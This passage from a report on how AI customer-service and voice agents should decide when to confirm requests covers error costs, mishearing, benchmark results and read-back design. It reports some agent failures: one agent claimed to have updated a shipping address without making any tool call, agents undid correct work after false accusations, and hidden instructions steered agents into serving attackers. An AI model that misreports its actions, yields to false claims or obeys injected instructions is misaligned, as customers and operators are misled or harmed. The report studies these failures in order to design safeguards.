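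Horvitz suggested another way to reduce L, by doing less when unsure. If LookOut couldn't identify the day of a meeting, it showed the user the whole week. An airline's agent could similarly hold a seat for an unsure customer before buying the ticket.

### When the agent misjudges its own chance of error

The rule needs an accurate estimate of q, which language models often fail to provide. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, derive a similar threshold for passing a decision to a person. They assume the person is always right, so d equals 1. They also prove that a consistent bias in the model's confidence, in either direction, raises the average cost, because an overconfident model acts too often and an underconfident one escalates too often.

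They then tested eight models on decisions such as loan approvals. In 66% of the 304 combinations of model and condition, the model overestimated its own accuracy. An average can hide these errors, as it did for GPT-5-mini. The model estimated its overall accuracy at 80%, close to the actual 78%, but its estimates for particular conditions ranged from 38 points too low to 27 points too high.

Even a model that reports some doubt may not act on it. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, gave ten models one point for a right answer, nothing for declining, and a penalty for a wrong answer. As the penalty rose from 0.1 to 100 points, the models hardly changed how often they answered. With a 100-point penalty, they should have answered only when at least 99% sure.

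The researchers then applied the correct threshold outside the model, using the confidence that each model had stated. On a set of very hard questions with penalties of 10 or more, all ten models scored better. But each still averaged below zero, which is worse than never answering, because its stated confidence was still too high.

So ordinary software should apply the rule, and q should come from records of how often similar requests turned out to be wrong. When DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju trained a small model to do the calculation from a stated accuracy, it made the right choice almost every time. Without that figure, it used a made-up one, and its success rate fell to about 84%. The models in both studies are no longer the best available, but a business can run the same tests on whichever model it uses.

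To show with 95% confidence that its agent's error rate is below 1 in 16,000, a bank would need about 48,000 checked transfers without an error. Few banks will have such a record for each kind of transfer, so the agent should confirm a $2,000 transfer however confident it is. Better estimates of q are more useful for small orders, where the threshold is a few per cent and q may be above or below it.

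### Whose loss counts

Horvitz uses the user's own values, and DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju have one person bear the costs of both errors and escalation. In a shop or a bank, these costs often fall on different people. The customer paid for the unwanted fries, while a confirmation would have slowed the restaurant's queue.

Suppose the bank bears only 1% of the loss from a wrong $2,000 transfer, or $20, but pays the full ten cents for each check. It would then check only when the chance of an error is above 1 in 160, instead of 1 in 16,000. At an error rate of 0.5%, the bank would skip the check because it would save the bank only 8 cents on average, even though it would save the bank and the customer $8 between them. Conversely, a business that bears the losses but ignores its customers' time will ask too many questions.

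This objection applies to how a business chooses values for the rule, since the rule doesn't limit L to the business's own losses. L should include the customer's loss, and c should include the customer's time. A business has little reason to count either unless refunds, regulation or the fear of losing customers gives it one. Letting customers choose when the agent should ask, as LookOut did, would also help, because one customer may want to approve every payment and another only those above $500.

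### Rare disasters and fraud

An average can also obscure a small chance of a ruinous loss. Imagine that 999 of every 1,000 wrong transfers cost $20 to sort out and one costs $50,000. The typical loss is $20, but the average is about $70, so a bank that uses the typical figure sets its threshold more than three times too high. The bank may not notice this from its records, because there is a 37% chance that 1,000 past wrong transfers include no $50,000 loss.

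Even the right average may be a poor guide for the customer, who can't spread the loss of a house deposit over thousands of other transactions. The business should therefore use averages only for losses that people can absorb. For larger losses, it should set fixed limits and require approval whatever q is, as Waghmare and Sufi do for irreversible actions.

Fraud is harder to handle because a fraudster can choose a request that seems certain, with clear wording and a complete account number, so the agent's q is low. Confirming doesn't help because the fraudster will say yes, which makes d zero. The rule correctly gives confirmation no value here, but that doesn't justify acting on the request. The agent's remaining choices are to refuse the request or hand it over.

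Agents also give way to customers who are merely insistent. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) tested agents that users had falsely accused of mistakes, and the agents often undid correct work. One remedy was a gate in the surrounding software that blocked irreversible steps until the agent cited checkable evidence or the user confirmed a second time. The gate cut this over-correction by about 72% and prevented damage even when the agent had already accepted the false accusation. But a fraudster would also confirm twice, so a bank's gate should require the account holder's approval through a separate channel, such as the bank's app.

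Waghmare and Sufi give some evidence for gates that don't depend on the agent's confidence. They replayed recorded agent sessions, including 29 in which hidden instructions had led the agent to do what an attacker wanted and the researchers could identify the step responsible. A simple rule that separated reading from writing would have paused 18 of these steps. A guard that also covered steps that could send information out after the agent had read data would have paused all 29. Across 1,209 ordinary sessions, it raised the number of approval requests by only nine, to 1,904. All 11 extra pauses came from treating visits to web pages as a possible leak. Nobody tested whether people would have refused the requests.

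A fraudster can also learn the threshold. If the agent assumes a 0.1% chance of error, the earlier numbers justify a confirmation only for losses above $125, so a fraudster could repeatedly send $120 without being asked to confirm. The agent should therefore add up the payments to each recipient over a day or more and apply the rule to the total.

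## Mishearing caused by noise, accents and spelled-out names

When a customer speaks, much of q, the chance that the agent has the request wrong, comes from mishearing. Some of it begins before the sound reaches the speech recogniser. A traditional phone line samples the voice 8,000 times a second, so it carries nothing above 4,000 hertz, where much of the difference between "s" and "f" lies. Mobile connections lose fragments of speech, and traffic or other voices mask some of the rest. The recogniser then selects the most likely words for the sound it receives, which tends to favour common words over rare surnames.

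An agent can also misunderstand words it heard correctly. "Mm-hmm" may mean "yes" or only "go on", and "get the large one" may be meant for a passenger. In one simulated call from *τ-Voice*, the agent was reading back an exchange of a jigsaw puzzle when the caller said "Give me a moment" to someone else. The agent stopped and replied, "Sure, take your time." An interruption like this can cut the read-back short, and an early "yeah" may then approve details the caller never heard.

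### Confidence scores and their blind spots

In a pipeline, the recogniser can attach a confidence score to each word. *Proactive for Uncertainty* (Peng, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes one way to calculate it. For each piece of a word, the paper's recogniser spreads probability over a vocabulary of 1,024 pieces. The score is high if nearly all the probability falls on one piece and low if several pieces share it. The word's score is the average over its pieces, and the software flags any word that scores below a chosen threshold. So when "fifteen" and "fifty" fit the sound about equally well, the agent gets a warning and can ask about the amount.

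A recogniser can give a wrong word a high confidence score, even when the speech is clear, if the speech contains an unfamiliar name or accent. The score also can't reveal a word that the recogniser left out, because a missing word has no score. If the recogniser transcribes "don't send four hundred" as "send four hundred", every remaining word may have a high score.

Peng and colleagues trained small detectors on the recogniser's internal signals to find more of these errors. At the same false-alarm rate, the detectors found 58% of the wrong words in recordings of financial conference calls, while confidence scores found 24%. In accented speech, the detectors found 39% and confidence scores found 13%. Confidence scores did better on one small set of synthesised instructions. Even the better method missed a large share of errors, so a transcript with no flags is weak evidence that the agent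 heard correctly.

A model that takes audio directly has no separate speech recogniser, so the surrounding software gets no confidence score for each word. Some services run a second recogniser to produce a transcript, but this may differ from how the model interpreted the audio. But the model can detect how something was said. Hugging Face's *Introducing Real World VoiceEQ* gives the example of a bank's agent asking whether a customer recognises a suspicious payment. A firm "yes" and a hesitant "yes" look the same in writing. The hesitant one is a reason to ask again, but many current voice models miss the difference.

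Some products now combine the two designs. GPT-Live-1, which OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* announced in September 2026, listens and speaks at the same time and can delegate reasoning and actions to another model. The model that fills in a bank transfer may therefore receive only text, in which case it can't take into account any hesitation in the caller's voice.

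If a business uses a pipeline, ordinary software can require a confirmation whenever the confidence score for an amount or a name is low. If it uses an audio model, it has to either rely on the model to ask or require a confirmation for every amount and name.

### What τ-Voice measured

*τ-Voice*, a March 2026 paper by researchers at Princeton and the customer-service agent company Sierra, compared voice agents with text models on the same 278 tasks. The tasks (114 in retail, 50 for an airline and 114 in telecoms) come from the text benchmark τ-bench and its successor. GPT-4.1 writes the caller's lines, and a speech synthesiser reads them aloud. An agent completes a task only if it leaves the database in the right state and gives the caller the required information.

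In the clean condition, callers have American accents and never interrupt, and there is no background noise. The line still compresses the voice as a telephone does, so the comparison can't show how much harm compression causes. In the realistic condition, callers have a range of accents, interrupt, cough and talk to other people. There is street or indoor noise, and the line loses about 2% of the audio.

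GPT-5, working in text, completed 85% of the tasks. With clean audio, xAI's voice agent completed 51%, OpenAI's 49% and Google's 31%. With realistic audio, they completed 38%, 35% and 26%. Most of the gap between voice and text was therefore present even with clean audio. Mishearing explains only part of the gap, because the voice models also had to answer quickly, while GPT-5 could reason at length first. GPT-4.1, a text model that does not reason at length before answering, completed 54%, only slightly more than the best voice agent with clean audio.

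The researchers then added one difficulty at a time to the retail tasks. "Turn-taking" covers interruptions, "mm-hmm", coughs and remarks to other people.

| Condition, retail tasks | Google | OpenAI | xAI | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 45% | 71% | 48% | 55% |
| Noise only | 40% | 67% | 46% | 51% |
| Accents only | 44% | 60% | 30% | 44% |
| Turn-taking only | 33% | 57% | 52% | 47% |
| All three | 30% | 45% | 39% | 38% |

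Accents lowered scores the most on average, but two of the three systems accounted for nearly all of the drop. Google's agent lost one point and xAI's lost 18. The small differences may be due to chance. Pooling a second run with the first lowered the top clean score from 71% to 68%, so xAI's four-point gain with turn-taking probably doesn't mean interruptions helped.

OpenAI's agent also correctly ignored only 6% of speech that needed no response, compared with 54% for Google's and 57% for xAI's. But Google's agent failed to answer nearly a third of the caller's turns, and xAI's interrupted 84% of them. An agent will sometimes follow a passenger's instructions if it reacts to everything, and will miss a correction if it ignores too much.

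### Why spelling a name out often fails

Two people reviewed 91 failed calls to find the causes. They chose tasks that text models could do but most voice agents failed on clean audio, and tasks that most voice agents could do on clean audio but not on realistic audio. The reviewers initially agreed on 76 calls and settled the rest by discussion. They attributed 14 failures to the simulated caller and 77 to the agent.

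Of the agent's 77 failures, 29 began with faulty reasoning, 26 with a wrong transcription and 12 with something the agent made up. In one call, it said it had updated a shipping address when it had made no tool call. The other ten failures were silences and calls that ran out of time. Because the researchers picked tasks where voice and text results differ, these proportions don't describe failed calls in general.

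Authentication, the step where the agent checks who is calling, was the main bottleneck in both groups. The agents had instructions to ask callers to spell names and email addresses letter by letter, and to ask again if the check failed. They still got the names and addresses wrong, and callers couldn't do anything they wanted until they passed the check.

Spelled-out words are easy to mishear because the names of B, D, P, T and V rhyme, and nothing in the surrounding sentence helps to tell them apart. The chance of an error also grows with the number of letters. If an agent gets each letter right 97% of the time (a made-up figure), it will get a ten-letter surname right about 74% of the time and a 20-character email address about 54% of the time.

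Overall accuracy figures don't show this problem. A recogniser's word error rate is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken. In February 2026 the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis (2026) measured a rate of 1.6% for the best recogniser on speech directed at voice agents. But on a test of key terms such as addresses and emails, Vals AI found that the best system matched 91% of individual terms and got everything right in 68% of tasks. If an agent needs four such terms and has an independent 91% chance of getting each one right, it will get all four right about 70% of the time.

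*DUPLEXWORLD* (Bhosale, Rajgarhia and colleagues, August 2026) found the same weakness. It tested five voice agents in 3,825 simulated conversations covering banking, insurance, travel, healthcare, logistics and street navigation. The best agent passed 49% of the time. In the five customer-service settings, the agents' word error rate for spoken credentials, such as the details callers give to prove their identity, was 17.1%. The paper describes this as about one credential in six, although a credential with several words has more chances to contain an error. The rates ranged from 10.4% for GPT-Realtime-2.1 to 33.3% for Amazon's Nova 2 Sonic, which attempted a credential in only a minority of its calls.

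Good hearing was not enough, however. GPT-Realtime-2.1 made the fewest credential errors but passed only 20% of the banking conversations.

A misheard name at the identity check usually does limited harm to the account because the lookup finds no match and the agent changes nothing, though a genuine customer gets no service. A misheard delivery address is more dangerous because a database will often accept any plausible one. The agent therefore has more reason to confirm a new address than a name it is about to look up, even if it is equally likely to mishear both.

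### How quickly the scores rose

By mid-November 2026, much better voice agents were available. Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Speech AI Model & Provider Leaderboard* listed τ-Voice scores of 79.9% for Phonic 1, 74.5% for GPT-Live-1 working with OpenAI's Astra model, 71.6% for Grok Voice 3.0 and 68.6% for Gemini 3.8 Live with extended thinking. The GPT-Live-1 score comes from a single trial.

These scores probably come from version 1.0 of the test. Artificial Analysis's *Speech to Speech Benchmarking Methodology* warns against comparing version 1.0, which has the original 278 tasks with GPT-4.1 as the caller, with version 2.0, which has 150 tasks with GPT-5.5 as the caller. BestHub's *First End‑to‑End Voice Agent Benchmark Shows Grok Leads* gives Grok Voice Think Fast 1.0's earlier Artificial Analysis score as 52.1% on 278 tasks, the same figure as in the November table. By 23 November the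 Chinese edition, Artificial Analysis's *语音到语音 AI 模型与服务商排行榜*, had labelled its chart "2.0", but the scores in its table had not changed.

In this one series, the best score rose from 52.1% in May to 79.9% in November. GPT-Realtime-1.5 scores 38.8% with Artificial Analysis, close to the 35% it scored under the original study's realistic condition in the March paper.

On Sierra's own leaderboard, which is a separate series, the best score rose from 30% for a model released in August 2025 to 67% for one released in April 2026. The April model is Grok Voice Think Fast 1.0, which Artificial Analysis scored at 52.1%. Comparing Sierra's 67% with the 79.9% in November would therefore show a gain of 13 points instead of 28. Differences in set-up can easily change scores this much. When Bhosale and colleagues changed only the language model playing the caller, the pass rate ranged from 27% to 58%.

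The higher scores don't prove that agents hear better. Sierra attributes the largest jump on its leaderboard to a voice model that reasons before it acts, and faulty reasoning caused more of the 91 failures than transcription errors did. Artificial Analysis has since added τ-Entity, which tests hearing more directly. The agent phones a simulated customer to collect one missing detail, such as a name, a code or an email address, and decides when to repeat it or read it back. It passes only if it records the detail correctly in all three conditions: an ordinary line, heavy noise and heavily distorted speech.

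Artificial Analysis also has human callers try the agents on simpler jobs, such as booking a dental check-up. Grok Voice 3.0 made the right final tool calls in 94.8% of these conversations. But under the rules for screening calls, a mismatched name counts as uncertainty in the transcript if the caller didn't spell it, so the figure is better evidence about dates and quantities than about names.

### Finding the cause before asking

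Paek and Horvitz's Quartet chose its question according to whether the user's words or goal were uncertain. In a May 2026 paper, Peng and colleagues distinguish two causes of uncertainty about the words, bad sound and unfamiliar speech. If noise covered a word, their system asks the customer to repeat it or move somewhere quieter. If the sound was clear but the word was unfamiliar to the recogniser, repeating it would probably produce the same error, so the system asks what the customer meant or how to spell it. Another detector looks for stretches of speech that produced no words. When detectors disagree about a word, the system treats it as unfamiliar first.

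A language model turns the diagnosis into a question, and the process can run for three rounds. The researchers compared this with a language model that chose among the recogniser's best guesses without asking anyone.

| Speech | Word error rate at first | Corrected without asking | After up to three rounds of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| News read aloud | 4.2% | 3.8% | 3.8% |
| Indian-accented English | 6.1% | 5.8% | 4.7% |
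| Financial calls with added noise | 17.6% | 17.1% | 12.1% |

Asking the customer about errors in clearly read news would have wasted their time, because the language model could fix the same errors from context. With accents and noise, the right word was often missing from the recogniser's candidate words, and only the speaker could supply it. This is a good argument for calibrated checking, although about one word in eight in the noisy calls was still wrong after three rounds.

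Detecting an error mattered more than identifying its cause. When the system misidentified the type of distortion, it still achieved about 60% of the usual improvement. But it failed to flag more than a quarter of the noisy utterances that contained errors, so it never asked about them and the errors remained.

Spelling could fail here too. In one example, the speaker had said "We were dunzo", slang for "finished". The simulated user spelled out D-U-N-Z-O, and the system ended up with "Zoe". This is a single example, and the word is not a customer's name, but as in the failed identity checks, the correction went through the recogniser that made the original error. Entering the correction on a phone keypad or sending it by text message avoids that recogniser.

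The benefits also depend on simulated users, who answered in a clear synthetic voice. When the researchers instead used cloned voices of the original Indian-accented speakers for the answers, the final error rate rose from 4.7% to 5.2%. A language model acting as judge rated only about 60% of the questions as natural, and a similar share as effective.

### Accents and fairness

Callers can move away from traffic noise, but they can't change their accent for a phone call. If an agent mishears people from one region more often, those people will fail more identity checks and have more orders to correct. Calibrated checking would prevent some wrong transactions, but only by asking these callers more questions.

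Peng and colleagues measured the difference with recordings of real people. Their recogniser got 3.7% of words wrong for American speakers, 6.1% for Indian speakers, 7.8% for Russian speakers and 9.7% for Japanese speakers. These results are for one recogniser, and τ-Voice suggests that the choice of system matters a great deal. On clean audio, xAI's agent completed 48% of retail tasks and Google's completed 45%, but with varied accents xAI's completed 30% and Google's completed 44%. A shop that compared them using only American voices would have chosen xAI's agent, the worse one for many of its customers.

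However, the accents in τ-Voice come from a speech synthesiser, which may make them too easy to understand. When Peng and colleagues tested their cloned Indian-accented voices, the recogniser got 2.8% of words wrong, compared with about 6.1% for the real recordings. The clones and the recordings used different sentences, but the clones had probably lost part of what makes the accent hard to recognise.

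Synthetic callers can also be too hard to understand for reasons unrelated to accent. Artificial Analysis adapted its voices from Sierra's public ones. Its set includes a Bengali caller meant to sound far away, a hurried and annoyed Senegalese caller, and an American woman in her eighties. A lower score with these voices may reflect distance, pace or age as well as accent.

Bhosale and colleagues found that the agent barely detected some synthetic voices. With the speech-detection software at its default setting, the agent did not respond to one voice in any of 27 sessions. Making the software more sensitive largely solved the problem. The researchers warn that differences between the synthetic voices are not evidence about the people those voices resemble.

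The synthetic tests are a good reason to look for unequal treatment, but they can't measure how much of it customers experience. A bank can estimate this better from its own records by counting callers who fail the voice agent's identity check and then pass the same check with an employee. Most of them will be genuine customers whom the agent misheard, and the bank can see whether some accents are over-represented among them.

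## How to confirm a request so that errors are caught

Grounding is the process by which two people establish that they have understood each other. Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in Communication*, divide it into two phases. A speaker presents something, then the listener accepts it by giving some sign of understanding. The second phase matters because the listener may have missed the words, misheard them, or heard them correctly but misunderstood them. They can move on once both believe that the listener's understanding is "sufficient for current purposes".

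How much evidence a speaker needs that they have been understood depends on the stakes. In *The Grounding Problem in Conversations With and Through Computers*, Brennan gives the example of Don and Michael, who are meeting at a restaurant. If Don will be at the bar anyway and it hardly matters when Michael arrives, Don needs little evidence that Michael caught the time.

People want more evidence that a phone number was heard correctly, because one wrong digit makes it useless. Clark and a colleague found that callers to British directory enquiries repeated the number back to the operator more than 70% of the time. The operators always split numbers of seven or more digits into the usual groups, which are easier to remember and repeat. Repeating an address back also exposes errors. In one recorded conversation, a speaker said "forty-nine Skipton Place", the listener repeated "Forty-one", and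 the speaker corrected it by saying only "nine".

An "okay" is weaker evidence that someone has understood than a repetition. Novick and Sutton, in *An Empirical Model of Acknowledgment for Spoken-Language Systems*, studied calls in which people got driving directions from a person playing the part of a computer. They point out that an "okay" showed only that the driver seemed satisfied, not that the driver had received the right message. One driver said "Okay" and then asked about going right on Speer Boulevard, when the correct turn was left. Similarly, a bank customer who says "okay" after a long read-back may have missed the amount.

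### The same flight request, confirmed two ways

Suppose a caller asks to fly from Chicago to New York on Friday, January 8, and the speech recogniser returns "Newark". The agent could confirm explicitly by asking, "You want to fly from Chicago to Newark on Friday, January 8. Is that right?" It could confirm implicitly by asking, "What time on Friday, January 8, would you like to leave Chicago for Newark?"

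Implicit confirmation saves a turn when the details are right, but a caller who hears the wrong city has to reject it and also deal with a question about the time. *Error Detection in Spoken Human-Machine Interaction* (Krahmer, Swerts and colleagues, 2001) quotes a caller who wanted to go from Eindhoven to Reuver. The system asked what day the caller wanted to travel to Winsum, then what day to Utrecht, and later whether the destination was Zutphen. The caller restated the whole journey each time.

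In *Metrics for evaluating dialogue strategies in a spoken language system*, Danieli and Gerbino compared two versions of an Italian railway timetable service in 1993. One asked for an explicit yes or no on each detail, while the other mostly used implicit confirmations. Twenty first-time users and then 15 of the laboratory's own staff tried both. The last column of the table is the average call length divided by the success rate. This is the average time a caller would need to succeed if they called again after each failure, with the same chance of success each time.

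| Callers | Confirmation | Success | Turns | Average call | Time per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-time users | Explicit | 77.6% | 20 | 5 min 15 s | 6 min 46 s |
| First-time users | Implicit | 51.0% | 11 | 3 min 20 s | 6 min 32 s |
| Staff | Explicit | 96.6% | 21 | 5 min 9 s | 5 min 20 s |
| Staff | Implicit | 83.3% | 11 | 2 min 59 s | 3 min 35 s |

For first-time users, the implicit version saved almost no time once failed calls are counted. For staff, whose speech the system interpreted more accurately, it saved about a third of the time. Confirmation style wasn't the only difference between the versions, because the explicit one also made better use of context and gave extra information about train services, which lengthened its calls. The system also interpreted only 51% of sentences correctly in the first trial and 59% in the second. Current recognisers do far better on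 ordinary speech, so implicit confirmation should now work well for most details that are easy to correct.

Implicit confirmation still has a weakness, because callers rarely correct its errors with a plain "no". Krahmer and colleagues analysed 120 calls to two Dutch train timetable systems. When an explicit confirmation was wrong, 56.6% of the spoken replies contained a "no" or an equivalent. When an implicit one was wrong, only 15.4% did (four out of 26). Most of the others just gave the right information. These corrections were also long, averaging 7.1 words compared with 3.4 after a wrong explicit confirmation, so the recogniser had more words to get wrong.

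The results also make callers look more reliable than they were, because the researchers left out 44 of the 487 exchanges, including those in which a caller accepted a wrong result by accident or on purpose. The percentages therefore describe how callers correct errors once they decide to, not how many errors they let through.

An agent that listens only for "no" will miss many corrections. Danieli found that Italian callers often repeated their request more loudly instead of saying "no". When the system asked "Do you want to travel from Milano to Arona?", one caller replied "From Milano to Roma." If the recogniser had misheard "Roma" as "Arona" again, the transcript would have looked like agreement. The agent should compare every detail in the reply with what it just said, and treat a repetition without a "yes" as a possible objection.

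A "yes" can also mislead. In the Dutch calls, about 6% of replies to wrong explicit confirmations contained one, such as "Yes, but to Amsterdam Amstel" from a caller whom the system had asked about Amsterdam's central station. The absence of a "yes" was still a good warning sign, since the other 94% lacked one and 88% of the replies without one followed an error. Krahmer and colleagues suggest starting with implicit confirmations and switching to explicit ones when replies like these indicate trouble. That is sensible for a timetable enquiry, but before a payment the agent should ask explicitly even if the call has gone smoothly.

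The agent should also remember what it heard earlier. Bohus's *Belief Updating in Spoken Language Interfaces* describes a method that revises a system's probabilities after every reply, as Williams and Young's dialogue manager did. In a worked example, a flight-booking system hears "Boston" and gives it a probability of 23%. It asks "Did you say Boston?" and hears something like "no no Austin Aspen". Aspen rises to 42%, Austin gets 23% and Boston falls to 10%. The system then asks "from Aspen… where to?" and hears "yes to San Francisco", which raises Aspen to 68%. A simpler program might delete Boston after the "no" and treat Aspen as certain after the "yes". In a user study, Bohus's method made a working system more effective and more efficient.

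### Read-backs in aviation and medicine

Air traffic controllers and pilots routinely use read-backs. *Analysis of Controller-Pilot Voice Communications from Kansas City* (Lennertz, Cardosi and colleagues, 2017) gives an example in which a controller tells a pilot to contact the next control centre on 125.46, and the pilot repeats "twenty-five forty-six". The controller then has to listen for mistakes. When a voice agent repeats a customer's request, the customer has to do this checking.

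Air traffic controllers are trained to catch mistakes when pilots read instructions back to them, but they still miss many. In recordings from US airport towers in the 1990s, pilots made mistakes in 1% or fewer of their read-backs, and controllers left about 40% of those mistakes uncorrected. A later study of the radar rooms that handle traffic around airports found mistakes in 6% of read-backs, of which controllers missed 92%. These figures imply that mistakes went uncorrected in at most about 1 in 250 read-backs in the towers and about 1 in 18 in the radar rooms, though differences in method may explain much of the gap.

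So it's unsafe to assume that a read-back catches most errors. If customers catch 60% of errors, then under the earlier rule, with a $4 burger order and a ten-cent check, the agent should confirm when the chance of error is above about 4%. If they catch only 8%, the threshold is about 31%, and the restaurant would do better to improve the read-back than to ask more often.

People miss errors partly because they hear what they expect. In 386 incident reports about exchanges between pilots and controllers, the most common contributing factors included pilots accepting the instruction they expected instead of the one the controller gave, and controllers having too much to do. A parent ordering for three children through a loudspeaker is also likely to be busy and to hear what they expect.

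Hospitals use read-backs for urgent laboratory results. In *Improving Patient Safety by Repeating (Read-Back) Telephone Reports of Critical Information*, Barenfanger and colleagues (2004) had laboratory staff ask the person taking the call to repeat the message. They found and corrected errors in 29 of 822 calls (3.5%). Given what a doctor might do with the wrong patient's result, the read-back is worth the few seconds it takes. The count can't include errors that neither person noticed.

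Nurses who take a drug order by telephone normally write it down first and then read out what they wrote, which checks the record as well as their hearing. An agent should likewise build its read-back from the arguments of the tool call it is about to make. If the transcript contains "four hundred" but the model has entered 4,000 as the amount, a read-back based on the transcript will sound right and the bank will send ten times the intended amount. The agent should also follow the hospital practice of saying easily confused numbers in two ways, such as "fifteen, one five", so that nobody mistakes fifteen for fifty.

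### Why people stop paying attention

A confirmation also loses its effect when it is repeated, which psychologists call habituation. For *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain* (2015), Anderson and colleagues scanned people's brains while they looked at computer security warnings. Activity in the areas that process vision fell sharply the second time a person saw the same warning, but fell less for warnings that changed their appearance. This suggests that the problem begins before people consciously decide to ignore a message, although a weaker brain response doesn't prove that someone would click the wrong button.

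Better evidence about how users behave comes from their use of AI agents. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, can ask for permission before it runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls the effect of seeing many of these requests "approval fatigue". Users approve 97% of the requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). That figure is weak evidence on its own, because most of the requests are probably for harmless actions.

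Anthropic also reports an experiment that avoids this difficulty. A research firm had 1,053 paid testers work with the agent and replaced one permission request in each session with one for a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

An automatic classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands. People caught only six that it missed, so using both would have stopped 943, less than one percentage point more than the classifier alone. Anthropic published these results to justify making the classifier the default, and the testers were not protecting their own files. Judging whether a technical command is dangerous is also harder than checking a restaurant order, because customers know how many sweet teas they want. The 13.6% therefore shouldn't be applied to drive-throughs or banks,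 but a similar decline over a session is a risk for any agent that asks often.

The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents before starting work. Some of those rejections will reflect a change in preference rather than a caught error. But a plan gives people something worth reading and a single decision to make, while a series of small requests encourages them to approve out of habit. A retail agent that needs approval to change four items in an order should describe all four changes and ask once.

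### Choosing what to say, and where

How much an agent should confirm at once depends on what the customer has to compare. Account numbers, spelled names and addresses must be repeated exactly, so the agent should read them in short pieces and pause after each. One confirmation is enough for related details, such as the cities, date and time of a flight. *Requesting confirmation*, a guide for designers from the speech company Nuance, warns that unnecessary confirmation can double the length of a call. It recommends grouping related items, and asking explicitly when confidence is low, when an action can't be undone, or before a payment.

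If the customer says something in the group is wrong, the agent shouldn't start over. In a sample call from Danieli and Gerbino, the explicit version asked whether the caller wanted to go from Trento to Milano. Only Trento was wrong, yet the system needed four more questions to settle the two cities. It should have accepted "No, from Torino" as a complete answer and confirmed only the new city.

A screen is better than a voice for anything long, because the customer can reread the text. This is one reason US aviation has been moving routine instructions from radio to written messages. Lennertz and colleagues note that such messages avoid read-back errors altogether, though a controller can still send the wrong instruction and a pilot can misread the right one. A drive-through can show the order as it builds up, and a bank can send the details of a transfer to the customer's app. The agent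 should still ask the question aloud, since a caller may be driving or may not see well.

When the agent has to confirm a request by speech, it should give all the details before asking the question, because a customer who hears "Shall I book this?" first may say yes before the agent has reached the date. The detail that is most likely to be wrong, or would do the most harm if it were, should come last. People can hold only a few items in memory, and the last one they heard is usually the easiest to compare with what they meant. Legal notices and thanks shouldn't come between that detail and the question.

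The possible answers should also be unambiguous. If the agent asks "You don't want a return flight?", both "yes" and "no" can mean that the customer doesn't want one. A screen that asks "Cancel your booking?" and offers the buttons "OK" and "Cancel" has the same fault. "Cancel my booking" and "Keep my booking" are clearer. On the phone, the agent can ask the customer to say "book it" or "change it". These phrases sound less alike than "yeah" and "nah", and a customer who says "book it" is less likely to be talking to someone else. If the reply is silence, "mm-hmm" or "yes, but", the agent doesn't have approval yet.

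For small orders, confirming only what is unusual is often best, because it gives the customer less to listen to and a reason to pay attention. A restaurant's agent that hears "a cheeseburger, no pickles, and nine sweet teas" could ask "That's nine sweet teas, and no pickles on the burger?" without repeating the cheeseburger as an item. The request for no pickles is worth confirming because most of the inaccurate orders in Intouch Insight's visits involved a requested change that the agent had mishandled.

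But this method misses mistakes that look ordinary, such as when the agent hears four burgers instead of three. It works well to show the full order on a screen and ask aloud about the odd item. The business also has to show the whole order if the law requires this before the sale becomes binding.

### When the customer has the wrong details

A read-back can't catch an error when the customer believes the wrong information. If a customer copies an account number from a forged invoice, the agent will repeat every digit correctly and the customer will say yes. Reading more slowly or asking twice won't help. The confirmation has to include something the customer doesn't already know, from a source that the error hasn't affected.

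Under the UK's Confirmation of Payee, the sender's bank asks the recipient's bank whether the name the customer entered belongs to the account before it sends the money. British banks used to rely on the account number and sort code (the number that identifies the bank and branch) and didn't check the name. The check can return a match, a close match, no match, or a message that it is unavailable. The bank shows the customer the real name if there is a close match but not if there is no match, because otherwise anyone could use the check to look up who owns an account.

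The Payment Systems Regulator ordered the six largest banking groups to introduce the check in 2020, and in 2022 it ordered about 400 more firms to join. Losses from customers tricked into sending money were £456 million in 2019, the year before the check began. According to UK Finance, the banks' trade body, these losses were £421 million in 2020, £583 million in 2021 and £451 million in 2024.

So the check hasn't ended this type of fraud. The totals can't show how much it prevented, because online shopping grew during the pandemic, fraudsters could move to accounts at firms that didn't yet take part, and banks introduced other protections over the same years. Isolating its effect would require comparing similar payments with and without the check.

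A name check also fails to expose some frauds. Someone selling a laptop that doesn't exist can give the true name on the account and get a match. Other fraudsters prepare the victim for a mismatch by saying that the company uses a different name for its banking. The check should be most useful against mistyped numbers and against criminals who pose as a business the customer knows, because in those cases the customer has the right name but the wrong account number.

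When confirming a request, an agent can add a detail the customer didn't give. If a customer books a hotel in Portland, the agent can say that it's in Maine, which a customer thinking of Oregon will notice. If someone orders a printer cartridge by its code, the agent can name the printers it fits. These details let the customer check whether their own information is right, which repeating the request can't do.

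### Rewriting a bank's confirmation

Imagine a customer in the UK asks a bank's voice agent to pay a roofing company they haven't paid before. The agent replies: "Great, so I'll just go ahead and set up that payment for fourteen fifty from your usual account to the payee you gave me. Please be aware that payments can't always be recovered. You don't want to change anything, do you?"

A better version is about as long: "I haven't sent this payment yet. It's one thousand four hundred and fifty pounds from your current account to a new payee, and the name on the account matches Hartley Roofing Limited. Say 'send it' or 'stop'."

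| Original | Rewritten | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "I'll just go ahead" | "I haven't sent this payment yet" | The original suggests that the decision is already made, so the customer may not realise that an answer matters |
| "fourteen fifty" | "one thousand four hundred and fifty pounds" | "Fourteen fifty" could also mean £14.50 |
| "your usual account" | "your current account" | The customer and the bank may disagree about which account is usual |
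| "the payee you gave me" | "a new payee, and the name on the account matches Hartley Roofing Limited" | The original gives the customer nothing to compare, while the new wording adds the other bank's answer and puts the costliest detail last |
| "payments can't always be recovered" | Left out | A warning on every payment soon becomes background noise, and this one separates the details from the question |
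| "You don't want to change anything, do you?" | "Say 'send it' or 'stop'" | Both "yes" and "no" could approve the original |

The software should fill in the amount and both accounts from the payment it is about to submit, and show them in the customer's app at the same time. It should not say that the name matches unless the other bank has returned a match.

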